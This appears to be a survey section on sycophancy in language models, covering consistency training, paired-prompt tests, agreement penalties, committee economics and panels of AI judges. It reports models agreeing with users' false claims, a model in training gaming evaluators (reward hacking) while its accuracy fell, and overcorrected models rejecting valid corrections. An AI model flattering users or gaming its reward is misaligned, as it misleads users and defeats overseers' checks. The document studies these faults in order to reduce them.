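*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early version of this idea. Google's PaLM models would agree with plainly wrong sums if the user did, even though they rejected the same sums when no opinion was given. Training on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth reduced this. The training worked best when it left out claims the model could not judge correctly without seeing an opinion, presumably because the model had no correct judgment of its own to fall back on for those claims.

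In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on their own answers instead of prepared ones. They asked a model a plain multiple-choice question, saved its answer, and trained it to give the same answer when the user said he preferred a wrong option. In a second method, they trained the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, to match across the two prompts. They tested both methods on MMLU, a broad exam. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

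| Model | Before | Matched answers | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

After matching answers, accuracy on the plain exam rose slightly in the four Gemma models and fell only from 90.3% to 89.1% in Gemini. Training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, instead of fresh answers lowered its accuracy to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic than before.

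In these experiments the user's suggestion was always wrong, so ignoring it never made a model's answer worse. But users are often right in practice, and training a model to answer as if it had never seen their opinion teaches it to report 10 when the best estimate is 8. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) is mainly about this danger.

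One way to reduce this drawback is to treat social pressure and evidence separately. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) defines a good model as one whose answer changes with evidence but not with pressure. Its reward has separate terms for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the information in the prompt, along with three others. Across five models, training with this reward lowered sycophancy on every measure in the paper. It also reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test where users suggest an answer in advance, a form of pressure that the training had not included. Pressure and evidence are hard to separate, however, because a knowledgeable person's sincere opinion is both.

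Paired training also relies on the model's plain answers being good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic problems in which users proposed correct answers and the model confirmed them. The models then also confirmed wrong answers. Applying the two DeepMind methods to these models raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points with matched answers and 18.8 with matched activations. The first increase varied enough across 20 runs that it could be due to chance, but the second did not.

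Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with DeepMind's results to how the models behaved before consistency training. DeepMind's models usually answered plain questions well, but the sycophantic models often showed the same fault even on those questions, and training spread it. Africa and Mani also compared Llama models with and without instruction training. Across their consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the models without instruction training and hardly changed in those with it. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before using these methods.

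### Testing with paired prompts

Paired prompts are also useful for measurement because they leave the model unchanged and discard no context. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures how much a model's chance of picking an answer rises, compared with the plain prompt, when the user suggests that answer. A model that chooses a wrong answer 15% of the time on the plain prompt and 55% of the time when the user suggests it would score 40 points. *SyPS* (2026) uses eight versions of a prompt and compares each with a neutral one.

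Counting changed answers can still mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such a count mixes up how far an opinion moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a user's opinion cuts the odds a model gives to the right answer by two-thirds. A model that was 55% sure falls to 29% and switches, while one that was 95% sure falls to 86% and doesn't. The opinion influenced both models equally, but the count would include only the first.

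A different kind of pair works even when nobody knows the right answer. The tester describes a quarrel from one person's side and then from the other's. A model that tells each person they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself, whoever was to blame. Yang and colleagues include these flipped pairs in their measure of moral sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that, on the benchmark that introduced the test, 11 models sided with whichever person was asking in 48% of cases. The test helps somewhat with personal advice, where outcome rewards are hardest to apply, but a model could pass it and still be biased, for example by always blaming the husband in a marital quarrel.

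### Inferring opinions from memory and identity

Every form of blinding assumes the developer knows where the opinion is. But a model can also infer it from what the user has said about himself. In one of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, the user describes his background and core beliefs, then asks which side of an argument the model supports. Deleting a suggested answer would not remove these clues. Training a model to win approval encourages it to use them, much as wanting re-election encourages an official to commission polls.

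In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied the effect with real conversations. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave several models either those conversations or a short profile of the user, like the memory that commercial chatbots keep, and asked for personal advice. Profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with advice given without context. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

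The same study tested inference more directly by asking two of the models to work out each student's political views from the conversations and having the students judge the results. GPT-4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude for 45%. The students also rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the models' political explanations reflected their own views. The explanations leaned about a quarter to half a point further towards a student's politics, but only when the model could infer them correctly.

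Inference about the user doesn't fully explain how context affects agreement. Some models in the study became more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise found that a conversation with a different person increased unwarranted agreement, while long analytical text slightly reduced it. A friendly exchange may simply make a model more agreeable.

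A developer could also hide the user's history, but it may include facts needed for the answer, such as an allergy or a budget. Separating these facts from clues to the user's opinions is much harder than deleting the words "I believe".

### Beliefs that most raters share

Blinding can stop a model from flattering one person's stated view, but not from learning what raters in general believe. Suppose a misconception is so widespread that raters choose the answer containing it in 70% of comparisons. The reward gap in its favour is then about 0.85, even if no user mentions it. A model that repeated the misconception 20% of the time before training would repeat it 37% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 3.

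The raters' belief reaches the model through the reward, even if the prompt contains no hint of it. The model is then like Maskin and Tirole's official, who panders to what the electorate as a whole believes.

Paired prompts would not reveal a misconception that raters share, because a model that gives the popular wrong answer whether or not the user endorses it scores zero, the same as a model that is always right. Paired training would even train the model toward the misconception, since the target is the model's own answer to the plain question. To remove the error, a developer needs either a check against the truth or some raters who do not share the belief.

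## Rewarding disagreement

An evaluator can reward an adviser for contradicting her opinion instead of hiding it from him. Suppose she approves 80% of the time when he agrees with her and 50% of the time when he disagrees, whether or not he is right. If approval is worth 1 to him, agreeing earns him 0.8 on average and disagreeing earns him 0.5. If she adds a bonus below 0.3 for each disagreement, he still does best by always agreeing. If the bonus is above 0.3, he does best by always disagreeing, so in either case his advice doesn't depend on what he knows.

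She could instead pay the bonus, b, only when his disagreement proves right. If she always learns the truth and he thinks she is wrong with probability r, he gets 0.5 + br on average by disagreeing, so he disagrees when r is above 0.3 ÷ b. At b = 0.6, he disagrees whenever he thinks she is more likely wrong than right. At b = 0.4, he must be more than 75% sure she is wrong, and at b = 1, he sometimes disagrees even when he thinks she is probably right. If she learns the truth only a quarter of the time, the bonus must be four times as large to have the same effect.

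A flat bonus can still help alongside a reward for accuracy. A bonus of exactly 0.3 cancels his gain from agreeing, so even a tiny reward for being right makes him honest. But to set this bonus correctly, she has to know the size of her own bias. If she sets the bonus at 0.35 and pays 0.1 for a right answer, he disagrees whenever he thinks there is more than a 25% chance that she is wrong.

### Paying for early warnings

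Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, design a contract that rewards reporting bad news. A firm hires a worker for a project but cannot see how hard he works. Partway through, he privately learns the project's chance of success, and the firm can cancel the project if he reports that the chance is low. The best contract pays the most for success, the least for failure without a warning, and an amount in between for a warning that leads to cancellation. If a warning pays 35% of the success bonus, the worker gives one whenever the chance of success is below 35%, because he would expect to earn less by carrying on.

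Paying for warnings is difficult because nobody finds out how a cancelled project would have ended. A lazy worker can collect the payment by giving a warning, so the firm has to offer a larger bonus for success to keep him working. Suppose that if the worker is idle, the project's chance of success is drawn at random from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. If he works hard, which costs him 1, the chance is the higher of two such draws. The firm gains 60 if the project succeeds and loses 60 if it fails.

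| The firm cancels when the chance of success is | Success bonus | Pay for a warning | Average pay | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.0 | – | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Below 35% | 8.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 18.2 |
| Below 50% | 12.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 16.5 |

A project breaks even at a 50% chance of success, so once the firm has a warning, it will want to cancel anything below that. Yet the firm does better to promise in advance to continue projects with a chance between 35% and 50%, even though it expects to lose money on them. If it cannot keep the promise, most of the benefit of asking for warnings disappears, and Levitt and Snyder find that such a firm may prefer not to ask for them. The firm can avoid the problem by letting the worker decide whether to cancel, or by giving a team its own site and budget so that managers interfere less.

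A firm pays nothing extra for honest warnings if it responds in a way that keeps the project running. It might, for example, license another company's technology as a backup and still see how its own project turns out. Levitt and Snyder also point out that auditors and outside consultants can easily deliver bad news because they did not cause it. A consultant who stays to fix the problem loses that advantage.

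The closest parallel in AI is an agent that reports that it cannot finish a task or that the user's plan will fail. A developer can give partial credit for such reports, much as with the refusal scores described earlier. The developer can also restart the task from the same point to see whether the agent gave up too soon. Levitt and Snyder's firm can only approximate this by continuing a few unpromising projects at random and paying a very large bonus if they succeed. When a user is mistaken about a fact, there is no project to continue, so the developer must learn the answer some other way.

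### Disagreeing for the sake of reputation

Some people disagree too much even when they aren't rewarded for it. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision makers who care about their reputation excessively contradict public information, including other people's recommendations.

Suppose the common view is that A is 80% likely to be true and B 20%. Able advisers know the truth, weak ones know only the common view, and nobody ever checks who was right. If all the weak advisers said A, saying B would prove that an adviser was able, so weak advisers are tempted to say B. The temptation ends only when they say B 20% of the time, as often as able advisers do. They are then right 68% of the time, but they would be right 80% of the time if they always said A. These weak advisers bluff because they know they are weak, whereas the adviser in the earlier example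 of career concerns conformed because he did not know how able he was.

Levy also finds that some decision makers avoid consulting advisers even when advice is free. Even advisers who care only about the outcome may bias their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to misuse them.

Reputation can also distort advice when the adviser and the evaluator want the same thing. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an evaluator who suspects that the adviser may be biased towards one decision. An unbiased adviser then has a reason to recommend the other one, even against her own evidence. For example, suppose a client thinks there is a 30% chance that a consultant always recommends closing factories, while an honest consultant recommends it half the time. A recommendation to close raises the client's suspicion from 30% to 46%, and a recommendation to stay open removes it.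 If the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. In the repeated version of the model, she protects her reputation so that her advice will count in future decisions, not out of vanity.

An adviser who fears looking like a yes-man may contradict his boss even when she is right. A model has a similar incentive if its grader checks for signs of sycophancy but doesn't have the correct answer. The grader then marks it down for agreeing with a user who is right, so training will reduce correct agreement along with sycophantic agreement.

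### Sincere and assigned dissenters

An organisation can also encourage dissent by choosing people who want different things. In a 2009 model by the economists Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar, a manager picks a project and a subordinate carries it out. If the subordinate does not share the manager's tastes, she has more reason to follow the evidence, because he will work harder on a project he believes in. He also finds her choices more credible. But he is less motivated when she picks a project he dislikes.

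Other organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with sincere dissent in experiments published in 2001. Sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in listeners, while an assigned devil's advocate could lead listeners to think of more reasons for what they already believed. The experiments involved only people, but if the result carries over to AI, users may discount a model's objections when they know that a developer told it to object.

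The simplest way to give a model this kind of role is to put an instruction in the prompt. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, telling models not to be sycophantic helped somewhat, but *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found it unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and compared how often each model gave an answer when the user leaned towards it and when the user leaned against it. The instruction made some models less likely to side with the user but made Llama 4 Scout more likely to, and it helped least when the user sounded most certain.

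Bhalla and Gligorić then gave the models worked examples that consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most scores close to 0. Llama's fell from 0.97 to 0.07 when the user sounded moderately confident. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to oppose users slightly, opposed them more. When the user sounded certain, it scored −0.37, meaning it gave an answer less than half as often when the user favoured that answer as when the user opposed it. Bhalla and Gligorić report that their method did not make models less responsive to genuine evidence, but they could not test whether answers to contested questions became more accurate.

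### A penalty for agreement

Developers can also change the reward during training. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends rewarding truthful disagreement "when warranted", which a developer can do only if he can tell when that is. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for the case where he can. They look for the smallest change to ordinary training that stops it from increasing agreement with false claims. As before, r is an answer's score, β is the strength of optimisation, and A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects him. When the user's claim is false, the new reward is

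corrected reward = r − λA

The derivation of the penalty λ, which is their Theorem 6, has three main steps.

1. Start with the model that ordinary training would produce. Among all the models that agree with false claims no more often than the untrained one did, find the one closest to it. The measure of distance is KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
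2. The constraint concerns only the total rate of agreement. The closest model therefore reduces the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor and rescales the rest. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every agreeing answer has exactly this effect. The model's preferences among different corrections do not change, so it still favours a clear one over a confusing one.
3. Choose the penalty that returns agreement to its original rate. Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and M₀ the average over correcting answers. The penalty multiplies M₁ by e^(−βλ), and agreement stays at its original rate when the result equals M₀.

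This gives

λ = ln(M₁ ÷ M₀) ÷ β

If M₁ is smaller than M₀, ordinary training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

When every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, the penalty λ is 1. In the earlier mixture of tactful and fawning answers, the average reward gap was −0.09, but the penalty is about 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 3. A developer who looked only at the average gap would apply no penalty, and one who trained harder without recalculating the penalty would set it too low.

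Like the flat bonus of 0.3 in the opening example, the penalty cancels an advantage without rewarding anyone for being right. It returns the model to its rate of agreement before this stage of training, which may already have been high. To bring a model from 50% agreement down to 10%, a developer would have to raise the penalty by another 2.2 points at β = 1.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for agreeing with any false claim, which keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Suppose a model agrees half the time on each of two prompts, and agreeing earns one point more reward than disagreeing on the first prompt but the same reward on the second. At β = 1, a shared penalty of 0.5 keeps the average at 50%, but agreement rises to 62% on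 the first prompt and falls to 38% on the second.

The developer also needs software that can recognise agreement, such as another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their views, and that neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement. The employee who said there was "still hope" for his doomed deal might well avoid the penalty. Heavy training would favour answers like his, because they please the user and the software doesn't recognise them as agreement.

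Evidence for the penalty is limited. Shapira and colleagues describe their own correction as theoretical, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. No one has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty does.

### Overcorrection

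Training a model on examples in which it corrects users can also make it reject what they get right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three small open models. The user tentatively suggested the correct answer to 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. The table compares how often Qwen2.5-7B accepted these suggestions with how often it answered correctly when the user's question contained an error.

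| Method | Correct despite the user's error | Accepted the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| Beigi and colleagues' method | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Without any of these methods, the model was correct despite the user's error 11.5% of the time. Training on examples of disagreement nearly doubled that figure, but the trained model rejected more than half of the valid corrections. The other two models, LLaMA2 and Mistral, accepted even fewer after the same training (35.2% and 27.4%). Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rates for the untrained models, so it is unclear how many of these rejections the training caused.

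Their own method rewards each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer, and also rewards the final answer if it is right. It did best on both measures for Qwen. Rewarding only the final answer did much less to make the model accept valid corrections. As with the outcome rewards described earlier, the training may need to include some questions on which the user is right, because otherwise the reward for accuracy would go to any disagreement with the user.

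*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* gives the model better grounds for changing its mind. It defines two rates:

- **Unsupported yielding** is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the user disagrees without offering evidence.
- **Rational updating** is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects after seeing relevant evidence.

The researchers trained four open models on pairs of better and worse replies. One set of pairs taught them to resist pressure, another taught them to accept evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking test.

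| Training | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating when the user states the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training the model only to resist pressure harmed its use of evidence more than it improved its resistance. The combined training kept most of the improvement and avoided the harm, but it was less successful elsewhere. With Qwen3-8B, which seldom yielded to begin with, it failed to improve both behaviours on three of the four tests. Training only to resist pressure did not always harm the use of evidence, however. On questions about obscure people and works, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 41.9 points and also improved its use of evidence.

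Other researchers have also mixed the two kinds of example. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) trains models that take spoken questions, using 3,750 examples of resisting misleading feedback and 1,250 of responding to valid correction. The proportions could matter, because a model trained mostly on examples of bad feedback may learn to distrust feedback in general.

The most recent models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user and one from an apparently reliable source. Half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looked far less sycophantic. But it also adopted the reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet.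 Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models follow other sources less often.

The two behaviours may depend partly on the same weights. When the researchers disabled a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Developers might therefore struggle to remove one behaviour without affecting the other, although the combined training on Llama suggests that this is sometimes possible.

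Whether a model has overcorrected depends on the standard used. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, because even good evidence can point to a wrong answer. By that standard, a model that ignores a user who says "I am not sure" without giving reasons has not necessarily made a mistake, even if the user is right. Some of the rejections that Beigi and colleagues counted may therefore have been reasonable, but refusing to use a relevant reference note is harder to defend.

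### Measuring both kinds of error

A model that ignores users altogether would pass any sycophancy test that uses only false claims. To catch this, a developer also has to measure how often the model rejects claims that are true or well supported.

Suppose a model agrees with 90% of users' true claims and 30% of their false ones. The developer cannot tell which claims are true, so he applies an agreement penalty of 1 to all of them, at β = 1. The model then agrees with 77% of the true claims and 14% of the false ones. Whether it makes fewer errors in total depends on how often users are right.

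| Share of users' claims that are true | Errors before the penalty | Errors after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 18% |
| 80% | 14% | 21% |

The penalty reduces total errors only if fewer than about 55% of users' claims are true. That share probably varies by subject, so the same penalty could reduce errors on common medical myths but increase them when programmers describe their own code. In both cases, a test containing only false claims would show that sycophancy had fallen by more than half.

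## Using several independent evaluators

An agreement penalty works well only if the developer can tell which of a user's claims are false. When he can't, he might ask several raters instead of one so that their random mistakes cancel out. If each of five raters independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, the majority picks it 84% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes a majority vote less reliable than a single rater when raters lean the wrong way. If each of the five raters independently has a 70% chance of preferring an agreeable falsehood to a correction, the majority prefers the falsehood 84% of the time. Developers can make this worse by keeping only comparisons on which enough raters agree, a strategy that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes as common. The table extends the example to a model that agrees with the falsehood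 20% of the time before training.

| Votes the developer trains on | Comparisons the falsehood wins | Reward gap | Agreement after training, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's vote | 70% | 0.85 | 37% |
| The majority of five | 84% | 1.64 | 56% |
| Only unanimous votes of five | 99% | 4.24 | 95% |

If the developer instead trains on all five votes separately, the gap stays at 0.85. The extra raters help him measure the bias more precisely but don't reduce it.

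### Evaluators with different beliefs

Several evaluators can also weaken the incentive to pander if they disagree with each other. Suppose an adviser earns 1 for telling his evaluator what she already believes and 0 otherwise. If he knows she favours A, the reward gap between saying A and saying B is 1. Now suppose his employer picks the evaluator at random after he reports, from a pool in which 60% favour A and 40% favour B. Saying A earns him 0.6 on average and saying B earns him 0.4, so the gap is 0.2. By the earlier g ÷ (1 + g) rule, the probability of a check needed to keep him honest falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

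This benefit comes from uncertainty about who will judge, and a majority vote removes much of that uncertainty.

| Who decides the reward | Reward gap | Check probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator known to favour A | 1 | 50% |
| One evaluator picked at random | 0.20 | 17% |
| The majority of 5 picked at random | 0.37 | 27% |
| The majority of 25 picked at random | 0.69 | 41% |

When a large enough panel decides by majority vote, the adviser can predict its verdict almost as well as one boss's. Maskin and Tirole's official can do the same, because a position with 60% support in a large electorate is nearly certain to win. An employer who wants to discourage pandering should therefore pick one evaluator at random, or average the evaluators' scores, instead of counting votes.

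The adviser must also not find out who the evaluator is. *A Capture Theory of Committees* makes the related finding that keeping a committee's membership secret can make it harder for outsiders to capture the committee by winning over its members, because the uncertainty has the same effect as adding members. Peer review and student admissions often use anonymous committees.

In AI training, random assignment fails when users rate the replies to their own messages, because the prompt may already contain the evaluator's opinion. Separate raters avoid this, but only if they judge the claim by their own beliefs. Using a mix of raters doesn't help if they reward agreement with the user out of kindness, whatever the user claims. Heavier training can also offset a reduction in the gap, since a gap of 0.2 at β = 5 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 1.

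### Committees whose members have reputations

Panel members may also distort their judgements to protect their reputations. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, model a committee that must decide whether to go ahead with a project that looks unpromising at first. Each member privately judges the project to be good or bad. Able members are always right and weak ones guess, but no member knows whether he is able or weak. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was correct.

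Suppose a committee has two members, half of all potential members are able, and the committee goes ahead with a project only if both members judge it to be good. Two able members always agree, so agreement suggests ability. An outsider who hears that the committee went ahead puts the chance that a given member is able at 60%. That chance is 45% if the committee keeps the status quo and 33% if the members disagree in public.

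Members therefore have a reason to hide their disagreements, and they are tempted to approve the project when they are split, even though their evidence doesn't justify it. Visser and Swank find that the members who care most about their reputations have the strongest incentive to play down bad news. If members cannot misreport their information, a unanimity rule helps, because it gives the decisive vote to whoever cares least about reputation. Visser and Swank cite the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, as an example of a united front. Only 8% of its members' votes on policy between 1966 and 1996 were dissents.

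Economists disagree about whether publishing each member's vote makes panels more honest. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, finds that when outsiders see only the group's decision, members go along with existing biases. For instance, they vote against a reform more often if it needs a supermajority. Publishing individual votes removes this effect, but secrecy combined with the right voting rule can lead to better decisions than publishing does. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, explain that in Levy's model, competent members whose votes are published vote against the expected answer too often in order to stand out.

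In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's model, members care about their private interests as well as their reputations. Publishing votes restrains competent members, who know the right answer but may prefer another. Keeping votes secret lets incompetent members abstain without looking ignorant. Secrecy therefore works better unless private interests are strong. A laboratory experiment mostly supported these predictions.

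In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016), members talk before they vote. In public, weak members will not admit they are unsure. They also will not change their minds, because an able member never would. The paper's formulas give an error rate of 10% in secret and 20% in public when there are two members, both must approve any change, there are equal numbers of able and weak members, and weak members are right 60% of the time. Participants in the experiment also made more mistakes in public. Publishing only the votes did about as much harm as publishing the whole discussion, although the theory predicted it would do none.

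Evidence from a real committee is more favourable to openness. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examines the Federal Open Market Committee from 1970 to 2008. Until 1993, members believed that their discussions would stay secret. Openness reduced dissent on average, but the paper estimates that it made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, improving their recommendations in recessions and worsening them in booms. The paper attributes the overall improvement mainly to members suppressing their own policy biases in order to look competent and impartial. These results depend on a statistical model of which policy was right, but they suggest that a panel with less dissent isn't necessarily worse.

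### Publishing how many experts lean each way

Some panels include experts with known leanings, such as scientists whose research is funded by the industry they are assessing. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) compares three policies for such a panel. An auditor can keep the experts' leanings secret, publish each expert's leaning by name, or publish only how many experts lean each way. Under all three policies, the experts' reports are public and carry their names, and the auditor releases nothing about leanings until all the reports are in.

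In the model, a question has two equally likely answers. Each expert leans towards one of them, receives some evidence, and suffers a private loss if she reports against her leaning. When her evidence contradicts her leaning, she weighs this loss against the reputation for ability she expects to gain by following the evidence. The public eventually learns the right answer.

The public learns as much about the answer from the number of experts who lean each way as from their names. Suppose five of ten experts lean towards yes and five towards no. Their evidence is right 70% of the time, and when it contradicts their leaning, they follow it 20% of the time. Seven report yes, two more than lean that way. Someone who knows how many lean each way should be 87% sure that the answer is yes. Also learning who leans which way would not change that figure, whichever experts reported against their leaning.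 Someone who knew nothing about the leanings should be only 66% sure.

The policies differ in the incentives they give the experts. Let x be the chance that an expert follows evidence against her leaning. When x is close to zero, the reputation she can expect to gain by following the evidence is roughly proportional to x. For large panels, this gain is in the ratio 1:4:5 under the three policies:

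- **Names published (1).** The public expects an industry-funded expert to side with the industry whether or not she is able. Her known leaning therefore excuses her if she turns out to be wrong.
- **Leanings secret (4).** She has no such excuse, so a mistaken report does more damage to her reputation.
- **Count published (5).** The public still cannot excuse any particular expert, but it knows how many experts lean each way. An unusual report changes its view of who holds which leaning across the whole panel, and this strengthens the incentive further.

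The last effect needs a fairly large panel. On the same scale, the incentive from publishing the count is:

| Number of experts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Publishing the count therefore beats secrecy only in panels of ten or more. The ratio also assumes that leanings are independent and evenly split, that experts don't know their own ability, and that the public can't work out an expert's leaning from her employer or past statements. It applies to panels in which almost every expert follows her leaning. If everyone already followed the evidence, the three policies would give the same incentive.

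Lukyanov and Salakhov identify conditions under which publishing the count can lead some experts to follow their evidence, while under the other two policies all of them follow their leanings. One condition is that the experts' evidence is right less than about 72% of the time on average. Even when all the conditions hold, every expert may still follow her leaning when the count is published.

### What committee theory implies for raters

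Human raters evaluate an adviser, the AI model, but they also advise the developer, who decides whether to keep employing them. In that second role, they resemble the panels of advisers these economists study. If the developer drops raters who often disagree with their colleagues, the others have a reason to guess what their colleagues will choose, much like Visser and Swank's committee members. The developer can reduce this problem by having raters work separately and by not judging their quality by how often they agree.

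The developer can also use the information result of Lukyanov and Salakhov. If he knows how many raters leaned towards an answer beforehand, he can tell whether seven votes out of ten are evidence for it or only reflect those leanings. He doesn't need to hide individual raters' leanings from himself, because he can commit to paying raters for accuracy regardless of those leanings.

The 1:4:5 ratio itself probably has little direct use in training. AI judges have no reputation to protect, and the ratio assumes that the truth eventually becomes known. When the truth becomes known soon enough, the developer can reward the model for being right and may not need the panel.

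### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. They hope that the faults of several reward models will be harder for a model in training to exploit than the faults of one. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce this exploitation, known as reward hacking, but don't eliminate it. It tested reward models that differed from the start of their training and ones that differed only in its final stage. It also analysed several cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent.

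Researchers have since reduced the computing power that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions in which the reward models share most of their network, and others that average the parameters of several models into one. However, reward models that share most of their parameters seem likely to have the same faults.

The more recent *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In it, a model learned to solve school-level maths problems from the judgements of other models, without an answer key. Using several evaluators made the reward rise more smoothly than using one. But with extended training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as it had with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

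An agreeable falsehood could be an answer of this kind. Some ensembles use the lowest score any member gives, which protects against a falsehood only if at least one member scores it below the correction. If all the reward models learned from raters who favour agreement, perhaps none will.

### How independent AI judges are

Many developers now use panels of AI judges from different companies, assuming that their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this assumption using the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

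Shared errors distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the grader's were marked correct.

A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the actual number of judges. However many judges a developer adds, the effective number stays below 1 ÷ ρ.

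*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence related to another, for instance whether the second followed from the first, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Hossain and colleagues asked judges to choose the better of two answers when the preferred one was already known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The last effective number in the table comes from applying the formula to that paper's correlation.

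| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*: GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. On Kohli's three sets of questions, the effective number was 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

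Agreement among judges is weaker evidence when they share errors. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time on its main test, whereas judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge nearly matched the panel on this test (71.8%) and beat it on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer needs some correct answers to identify the best judge, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice in an unfamiliar subject. Giving more accurate judges more weight helped little. The established methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

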